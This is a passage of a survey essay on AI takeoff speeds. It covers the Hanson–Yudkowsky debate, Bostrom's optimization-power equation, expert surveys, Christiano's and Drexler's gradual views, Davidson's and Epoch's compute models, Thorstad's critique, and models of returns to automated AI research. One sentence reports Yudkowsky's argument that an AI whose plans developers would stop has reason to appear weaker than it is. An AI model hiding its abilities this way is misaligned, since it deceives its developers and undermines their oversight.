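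Hanson, in *How Different AGI Software*, accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance, but argued that such advances are rare and that most of the value comes from many small ones. In another post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he looked back on the whole debate as one about how "lumpy" AI progress is. AlphaGo Zero shows that one project can make a very large jump. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could play millions of games without waiting on the outside world. An AI doing research has to run experiments, many of them slow and expensive.

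### How large are the returns?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a question that evidence could settle, which was how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it invests its thinking in better algorithms or more hardware. He compared this return to k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor goes on to produce. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1.

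He described three cases:

- **Below 1.** Each further gain takes exponentially more work. If a million units of work return only the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8 units, reinvesting those 13.8 raises the return by about 0.00001. Even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would not be worth its cost.
- **Slightly above 1.** AI behaves like the present economy, in which discoveries pay for further discoveries and growth is roughly exponential. AIs gradually take over more of the work, and growth speeds up without a sudden break. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's view.
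- **Far above 1.** The first AI that can profitably reinvest its own work improves very quickly, by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers.

The reactor also shows why k alone does not determine the speed. In the first artificial reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, with the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's change to its own code is like a neutron that emerges at once, and a new chip factory is like a delayed one. The same return on research could therefore produce a takeoff that lasts months or decades, depending on how much of the improvement has to wait for factories.

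Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came mainly from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the previous step of similar size, so he saw no sign that returns had been collapsing. He acknowledged that this evidence is indirect, and it is a weak guide to returns above the human level. His question also applies to more than one machine, since he asked whether "a global population of AIs" could pass the threshold. An intelligence explosion could in principle happen across an economy like Hanson's.

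Chalmers had already given the missing step in Good's argument a name, the proportionality thesis. In the form that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers's 2010 argument then runs as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
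3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will be AI far beyond that, because each generation can design a better one and the gains stay in proportion.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that it holds if nothing intervenes, and sorted the possible obstacles into three groups. The first is structural. There may be little room above human intelligence, self-improvement may never start, or returns may diminish. The second concerns correlation. A machine could become ever better at designing machines without improving at the other things people care about. In the third group, the capacity for superintelligence exists but goes unused. A disaster or a shortage of resources might intervene, people might prevent it, or the machines might not be motivated to build successors. Hanson's objections mostly belong to the first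 group, and the second resembles the uneven abilities of current models.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes, hours or days. The speed depends on this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

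Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of effort produces little progress. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. The system itself begins to supply most of it at a point Bostrom called the crossover.

In this invented example, the human researchers supply a constant 10 units of effort. The AI's intelligence starts at 1, and the units of effort it supplies always equal its intelligence, so the crossover comes when its intelligence reaches 10. Recalcitrance starts at 2, so two units of effort applied for a year raise intelligence by 1.

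| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves with each doubling | 4 months | 6 months |
| Stays constant | 1.2 years | 9 years |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 2.6 years | 108 years |
| Doubles with each doubling | 6 years | 1,900 years |

The four cases look fairly similar until the crossover. After that, reaching 1,000 takes anywhere from about two months to nearly two thousand years. The speed of progress while people do most of the work is therefore a poor guide to the speed of the takeoff.

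Bostrom expected the takeoff to be explosive once it began. He thought recalcitrance might be low near the human level, since finding a single missing insight could turn a mediocre system into a powerful one. By then there might also be plenty of spare hardware, and a system that had just learned to read well could learn the contents of a whole library. These reasons apply mainly to the beginning of a takeoff, because spare hardware runs out and a system can learn those contents only once.

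The equation is also relevant to whether one system wins. If the leading project is six months ahead and its takeoff lasts a week, it finishes before any rival starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, competitors have time to copy its ideas, hire its staff or catch up on their own. High recalcitrance slows takeoff, so Hanson's world of many systems is much easier to reach if recalcitrance stays high. An economy that shared its improvements freely might reach it even in a faster takeoff.

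### Three forms and five routes

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group across many very general fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, somewhat as people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Collectives do best on work that divides into parts, such as building an aircraft, but have more trouble with problems that one mind must hold all at once. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two.

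He considered five routes, four of which do not require anyone to invent AGI.

In whole brain emulation, researchers would preserve a brain, scan it in great detail, turn the scans into a model of its neurons and run the model on a powerful computer. This would require little understanding of how thinking works, but the scanning and modelling technology did not exist in 2014, and Bostrom was confident that it would not arrive within about fifteen years.

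**Biological enhancement.** Parents could select embryos with genes associated with higher intelligence. Bostrom reported an estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 18.8, so returns fall quickly. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory could add much more. But each child would take about twenty years to grow up and would still have a biological brain.

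Implanted brain-computer interfaces might give people instant access to calculation and data. Bostrom doubted they would add much for healthy people, because surgery is risky and the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it.

**Networks and organisations.** Better institutions and communication could make humanity as a whole more capable. He thought this would mostly raise collective intelligence gradually and help people pursue the other routes.

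Bostrom thought artificial intelligence would probably be the first route to reach superintelligence. Brain emulation depends on several technologies that people could foresee, but a programmer might unexpectedly find the right design for an AI. Machines also have more potential than brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas processors run billions of cycles a second, and developers can copy software or run it on a larger computer.

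Later progress supports his ranking. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's original scenario less likely. This progress does not refute Hanson's economic argument, because AI systems could trade and copy improvements just as emulations could.

### What researchers expected

Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about the gap directly in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They surveyed attendees of two AI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. They were asked to assume that machines could already carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to give the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within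 two years and within thirty years of that point.

The median estimates were a 10% chance of a takeoff within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among the most cited authors, only 29 of whom replied, the medians were 5% and 50%.

Katja Grace and colleagues used a larger and more representative sample in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. They also used a more demanding starting point, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines would then become "vastly better" at all professions, a phrase that also covered vastly cheaper machines. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. When Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022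 with 738 respondents, the thirty-year figure was 60%.

The 2017 answers are hard to reconcile with one another. Respondents also gave a median probability of 80% that machine intelligence would make global technological progress dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within thirty years. Many of them apparently expected machines to transform research without becoming vastly better than people at everything. That is possible, but they may also not have thought much about either question. Researchers learn little directly from building AI about how an economy full of automated researchers would grow, and none of these surveys asked respondents what returns or delays they were assuming.

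## 2018 to 2024: gradual takeoff, AI services and compute-based models

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that revived Hanson's side of the debate without relying on brain emulations. He expected weaker AI to arrive first and transform the economy, so superintelligence would appear in a world already changing very fast.

He starts from the fact that developers try to make AI useful. If a company can build an extremely powerful system this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and it would still have been very valuable. People would therefore have built it, sold it and used it, including for AI research. He also thought that some AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before any AI was great at it.

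Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%.

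A "slow" takeoff can still be very quick. If output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, the three doublings take seven years in total. The test can also be written in terms of b, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If b is constant, a doubling that lasts D years starts D/(1 − b) years before output would become infinite. The four-year doubling ends 4b/(1 − b) years before that point, and the one-year doubling starts 1/(1 − b) years before it. The four-year doubling therefore ends by the time the one-year doubling starts whenever b is at least 0.25. Yudkowsky's 1996 series had b = 0.5, so if output had followed it, the takeoff would have counted as slow, with eight years between the start of the four-year doubling and infinite output.

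*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that Christiano's "slow" really means "smooth". A smooth takeoff could finish sooner than a sudden one, because weaker systems would help researchers build the strong ones earlier. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that regulation would keep useful AI out of much of the economy, and that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. An AI whose plans its developers would stop also has a reason to appear weaker than it is. In both cases, AI's abilities could improve smoothly while economic output hardly changed. These are good objections to the test, but they don't settle whether the technology itself will improve smoothly.

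He objected to the idea of a smooth takeoff by pointing to human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second eventually led to mathematics and spaceships. The second increase took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year, although nobody has a good reason to think the two histories are proportional.

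Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a few simple changes could produce a large gain in those abilities. AI companies, he argued, do look for such gains and would take them as soon as they could. Yudkowsky granted that this makes some difference. But he pointed out that brains selected for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. Some designs must therefore generalise far beyond the tasks that shaped them, he argued, and a developer could come across one suddenly.

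The development of language models has so far looked more like Christiano's gradual takeoff, because companies have sold successive generations and each was useful before the next existed. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so his test is still unresolved.

### Drexler's AI services

Christiano's argument doesn't depend on what the AI systems look like. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that they need not include any general agent at all. He reasoned as follows:

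1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a few at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

The result is recursive improvement without any system having to rewrite itself. One program might search for better network designs while another tunes the training settings and a third tests the results. Researchers had working examples of the first two by 2017, although people still had to define what the programs should search through.

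Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry to do this perfectly, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. One service develops new ones, so if a customer wants something no existing service can do, CAIS builds one that can. In his slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI".

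Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly treated a fast takeoff and a single winner as going together, but Drexler separated them. He thought recursive improvement of basic AI technology could be fast and need little human guidance, while people kept close control over the applications. He gave no dates, because his argument makes no assumption about how quickly people automate research or which tasks they automate first.

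The main objection is that integrated agents would outcompete services. An agent that keeps a whole project in memory does not need to pass work between specialists. It can also act without waiting for someone to specify each task, and a person who wants more money would pay a lot for an agent that could earn it unsupervised.

Drexler replied that services can include agents, as long as a separate development process builds them for particular tasks. He saw no use for an agent that keeps transforming itself. Such an agent would be harder to build than services based on the same technology, so by the time anyone could build it, customers could already get everything it offered from services. Central development also has the advantage of pooling experience. A developer of self-driving cars can train the next version on the millions of miles that the whole fleet drives in a day.

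Drexler's argument is a good reply to the claim that AI must rewrite itself to improve quickly. It is weaker on integration, because even if services could do every task, they might do it less efficiently than one agent. Developers have since built general models that translate, write code and plan, and these are more integrated than Drexler's examples suggest. But a separate development process still produces those models, and they do a growing share of the work in it, much as he expected.

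When research is partly automated, the people still doing some of the work limit its speed. If machines did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. Forecasters therefore need to know how the automated share grows to estimate how long a takeoff would last.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson made such an estimate in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and organisations could do it within a year. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world output of about $100 trillion. At 100%, it would be AGI at the level of a human professional,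 so Davidson's takeoff ends about where the step from AGI to superintelligence begins.

He first estimated the distance, meaning how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of tasks than for 20%. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, and he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence is thin:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which makes about 100,000.
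- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. If that held for a brain ten times as large, the gain would be about 120 points. A model ten times as large needs perhaps a hundred times as much training compute, so this suggests a distance of only about 100.
- Some jobs may require training on tasks that last a month instead of ten seconds. In that case the distance could be more than 100,000.

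Davidson next estimated how fast effective compute would grow without any help from AI. He expected investment to surge once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. The effective compute in the largest training run would then grow about fivefold a year, slowing to two and a half times a year once developers could no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. At the average pace, a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. A more detailed simulation that included further delays gave twelve years.

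The last step was to add the feedback from AI to research. If AI does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which speeds up research by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did. How much this helps depends on how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. On Davidson's best guess, the speed-up could be at most a factor of 1/(1 − x)³.

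| Share of tasks automated | Smallest speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Faster growth in the wider economy likewise pays for larger training runs. In the full model, equipment limits these gains. Software research needs chips for experiments, and Davidson guessed that even an unlimited number of AGIs would speed up hardware research only about a hundredfold without more equipment.

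With the feedback included, the twelve years fell to about five. The reduction isn't larger because AI helps most near the end, when little is left to cover. As a simplified example, suppose that people alone would take twelve years to get from 20% to 100% at an even pace, and that AI gives only the smallest speed-up in the table. The whole takeoff then lasts 4.8 years, with 3.6 years spent getting from 20% to 60% and 1.2 years on the remaining 40 percentage points.

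Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. After allowing for factors the model leaves out, such as sudden breakthroughs and delays in deployment, he kept a median of three years but widened the range to between about four months and twenty years.

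He gave much less attention to the step from AGI to superintelligence, which he guessed would take less than a year. AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a gain of about a thousandfold. But his simulation starts from a more cautious doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that train AGI, so the same speed-up would give only four doublings in a year, a sixteenfold gain.

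Neither number is enough to conclude that superintelligence would arrive within the year, because Davidson did not estimate how far it is from AGI. The gain also depends on how quickly research gets harder. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Later models include a much closer analysis of this ratio.

### What GATE changed

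Epoch AI, the research group that had programmed Davidson's simulation, later released its own model, *GATE* (2025). It keeps his idea of a gap, so automation stays at its starting level until training compute comes within a certain distance of the amount needed to automate every task. The share of automated tasks then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch also counts the computing power that a model uses while it works. Suppose that full automation takes 10³³ operations of training, the gap is 10,000-fold and the largest training run so far used 10³⁰. A quarter of the remaining tasks can then be automated. Letting the model use a hundred times as much computing power on each task can substitute for about ten times as much training, which would raise the share to a half.

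Davidson had assumed how fast investment would grow, whereas in *GATE* an imaginary planner chooses the investment that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what AI will be able to do, so it may invest earlier than real investors would. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which can delay investment.

Epoch's model makes rapid expansion expensive, because a chip factory takes roughly two years to build. It also caps how efficient hardware and software can become, and efficiency grows more slowly as it nears the cap, in proportion to the distance left on a logarithmic scale. If software could improve a millionfold in total, the same research effort would produce half the initial growth rate after the first thousandfold improvement.

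The largest difference for the study of takeoff is that research in GATE depends on spending. AI makes the economy richer, and some of the extra wealth funds research on chips and algorithms. GATE does not separately model AI automating AI research, so it captures less of the recursive self-improvement that Davidson wanted to measure. It also omits shortages of training data, so it may overestimate the speed of automation, and it omits AI's contribution to research in other fields, so it may underestimate economic growth. Epoch built GATE for comparing scenarios, so it does not give a single takeoff time like Davidson's three years.

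Later data on software would shorten the takeoff in both models. In Davidson's model, software efficiency grows by roughly a third each year once investment surges, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that it triples each year. Using their estimate in Davidson's simpler calculation would shorten the takeoff without help from AI from eight years to a little under five. If AI's help again divided the time by two and a half, the takeoff would last about two years. The effect would be smaller in GATE, because software that improves faster approaches its ceiling sooner.

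However, many of Davidson's shortest takeoffs depend on developers quickly raising the share of the world's chips that they use for one training run. In 2023, he thought they had room to raise it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 they would have room for a factor of only 10 to 100. The increase they have already made since 2023 can't speed up a later takeoff.

His median date for AGI was 2043, which now looks late. In the model, earlier AGI usually comes with a shorter takeoff, because if AGI needs less compute, the gap is likely to be smaller too.

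### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that growth of this kind would continue for long. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Christiano's slow takeoff could therefore happen even if Thorstad is right.

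Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offered. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were still available.

The historical record does not support the takeoff curve Bostrom had described, in which AI doubles in capacity in 7.5 months, improves a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinitely capable at 18 months. He assumed that capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, but the effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

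The same record is less of a problem for Davidson's model. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled just over four times. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, the same ratio Davidson used for hardware. His model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and it still predicts a takeoff of a few years because AI adds to the research effort faster than the problems get harder. In other fields, problems have become harder much faster. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. If AI software research turns out to be more like drug research than chip research, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research will be weak.

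Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion. A fixed bottleneck does rule out infinite growth. But even if people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could run at up to ten times the normal speed and fit a decade of progress into a year, which most people would call a takeoff.

Physical limits are a weaker objection, at least in the near term. *GATE* caps the world's computing at about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year because of the heat that computers give off. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 3 × 10²² a year, so reaching that limit would take nearly seven quadrillion of them. Money, electricity and factory space would run short long before then. Thorstad makes the same point, noting that a new chip plant now costs billions of dollars.

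His last argument about growth is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. This is a reason to doubt that a single mind would improve in step with its hardware. It matters less for a superintelligence made of many systems, because the number of copies that can run grows in proportion to computing power.

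Thorstad thinks that such an unusual claim about growth needs unusually strong evidence. His example is a hyperbolic curve that researchers fitted to the world's population in 1960, the same kind of curve that Solomonoff later derived for AI. They projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population grew two and a half times between 1900 and 1975, but then its growth slowed. In Davidson's takeoff, effective compute needs to grow 10,000-fold before AI reaches the level of a human professional, and it would have to grow further for AI to reach superintelligence.

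## 2025: growth models of AI research done by AI

Whether Davidson's forecast or Thorstad's doubts prove closer to the truth depends largely on how fast AI research gets harder and how fast AI adds to the research effort. In 2025 economists and forecasters built simpler models to compare these two rates. Most start when AI can do all AI research, and they hold the number of chips constant from then on. If progress still accelerated, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

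Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which one AGI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AGIs need three months for the six and four AGIs need four and a half months for the 18, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AGIs finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency in this example becomes infinite after eight months.

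Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

### The growth equation

Economists express the same idea in a standard equation:

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, meaning how much cognitive work AI can do on a given stock of chips, and R is the research effort. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

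While people do the research, software can grow steadily only if the research effort also grows. The two terms stay in balance when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. This gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β = growth rate of S ÷ growth rate of R

In other words, r is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, so forecasters can estimate it from the history of human research before AI takes over any of it.

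Once AI does all the research, R depends on S. If software doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Since β equals λ/r, that ratio is:

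b = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

This is the same b that determined the length of Yudkowsky's series of shrinking doublings, and it now depends on a quantity researchers can try to measure. The table assumes that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 4.5 years | 91 years | never |
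| 1 | as long as the last | 10 months | 20 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 months | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |

Raising r from 1.2 to 2 shortens the takeoff by less than six months, but lowering it from 1.2 to 0.7 lengthens the takeoff from months to years or decades. Much therefore depends on whether the true value is above or below 1.

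Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles. With r at 0.7, software improves 32-fold in the first ten months. For comparison, Forethought very roughly estimates the recent pace of AI progress from software, chips and spending combined at 64-fold a year. In a more extreme example, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software would then double about 30 times in the first year, equal to about five years of progress at the recent pace, before slowing sharply.

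A lower λ makes r matter less. If λ is 0.5, ten doublings at r = 0.7 take 21 months instead of four and a half years, while the explosion at r = 2 takes 6.3 months to reach infinity instead of 3.4. Automated researchers might have a higher λ than people, because copies can share a database or a memory directly.

The starting pace of one month per doubling is a guess. When Eth and Davidson wrote, AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained a leading model of 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. But if an AI needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand people.

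### Is r above 1?

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which reports an eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law. Thorstad cites this rise as evidence against an explosion. It looks much less discouraging in the growth equation, because output doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold.

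If AI supplied the research effort, an eighteenfold increase would also no longer take four decades. It would take about 15 months at the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Most of that growth, however, comes from chips and spending. If only software improved, tripling effective compute each year, the same increase would take more than two and a half years.

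Forethought collects estimates of r from several fields. Epoch AI made the first five in this table.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
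| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Computer chips | about 5 to 7 |

Image recognition is the most relevant field because it uses the same kind of neural networks as modern AI. Epoch's range for it is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not rule out a fizzle. Epoch also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers, which ignores changes in how good those researchers were. The estimate for algorithms in general is cruder still. It divides the typical improvement of 28% a year by the growth of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year.

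Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates for two omissions. Developers also improve a model after its main training, for instance by giving it tools, and these gains multiply those from better training algorithms, which might double r. New abilities may be worth as much as greater efficiency, and counting them might double r again. Their best guess for r from the historical record is therefore between 1 and 4.

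But researchers in all these fields had more computing power every year, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. To account for this, Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming hardware stays constant and people don't deliberately slow progress.

These adjustments are as large as the estimates themselves. Halving the figure for image recognition, for example, takes it from 1.4 to 0.7, from above the threshold to below it. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. That warning is fair for all of these models, because r is still partly a matter of judgment, even though the algebra correctly shows what follows from it.

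r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r falls to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably well above the first AI that can do all AI research. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. If so, just matching human learning efficiency would allow almost a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. This comparison supports a substantial burst of progress, but a millionfold gain would take about twenty doublings.

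### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. These hardware loops differ from the software loop mainly in how long each cycle takes.

A better algorithm can run on every existing chip within days, while a better chip design helps only once a factory has made enough of the new chips. Increasing chip production takes even longer, because new factories have to be built first. But building more factories requires no new ideas, so if AI and robots could do most of the construction, production could keep growing even after chip designers had run out of improvements.

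A slow research cycle can outweigh high returns. Suppose chip research has an r of 5, but the first doubling takes two years because factories have to produce the new designs. With λ at 1, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last, and the series ends after 4.7 years. For software with an r of only 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the series ends after nine months. The gap would be wider in practice, since no factory could keep cutting its production time almost in half.

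The historical figure for chips probably also overstates what automated researchers could achieve. Some of the improvement came from factories gaining experience and growing larger. Much of the industry's research budget pays for costly experiments, which extra researchers would not replace.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. Progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none would be alone.

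A simplified example shows why a little automation outside software can matter. With an r of 0.8, software progress alone would fizzle out. Suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, where r is 5, and the two effects add together. Chip research then contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, bringing the total to 1.05, just above the threshold of 1.

Davidson and colleagues matched a simulation to recent trends. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This is much slower than a software explosion with r at 1.2, but it requires less optimistic assumptions about software. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

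### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. If the supply of chips stayed the same, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists study such shortages with a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If experiments and research labour have equal weights, it is:

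F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour. All three start at 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K still at 1, the most that unlimited labour can achieve is therefore:

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

If ρ is −1, this ceiling is 2, so infinitely many researchers would at best double the output. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. There is no ceiling if ρ is zero or positive.

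Output can also take a very long time to reach the ceiling. Multiplying labour by 100 multiplies output by 1.98 when ρ is −1, close to the maximum of 2, but by only about 6 when ρ is −0.2, where the maximum is 32.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this does to the growth equation. They describe substitution by σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so that a negative ρ means a σ below 1. In terms of r, their conditions for an explosion on fixed chips are:

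- **σ above 1:** r must be above 1, as in the basic model.
- **σ equal to 1:** r must be above 1/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power in research. If computing power and labour have equal weights, r must be above 2.
- **σ below 1:** there is no explosion unless new ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last possibility fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. But a σ below 1 still allows a burst of progress. With a ceiling of 32, research could at first run up to 32 times as fast, and would then slow as it became harder.

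Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If computing power can easily replace researchers, a company should respond by buying much more of it per employee. They found that computing power per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, which puts σ at 2.58. At that value, chips and researchers can easily replace each other, and nothing prevents an explosion as long as r is above 1.

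They got almost the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of computing power. This version assumes that an experiment is useful only if it is close to the size of the best current models. Those models have grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their growth model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

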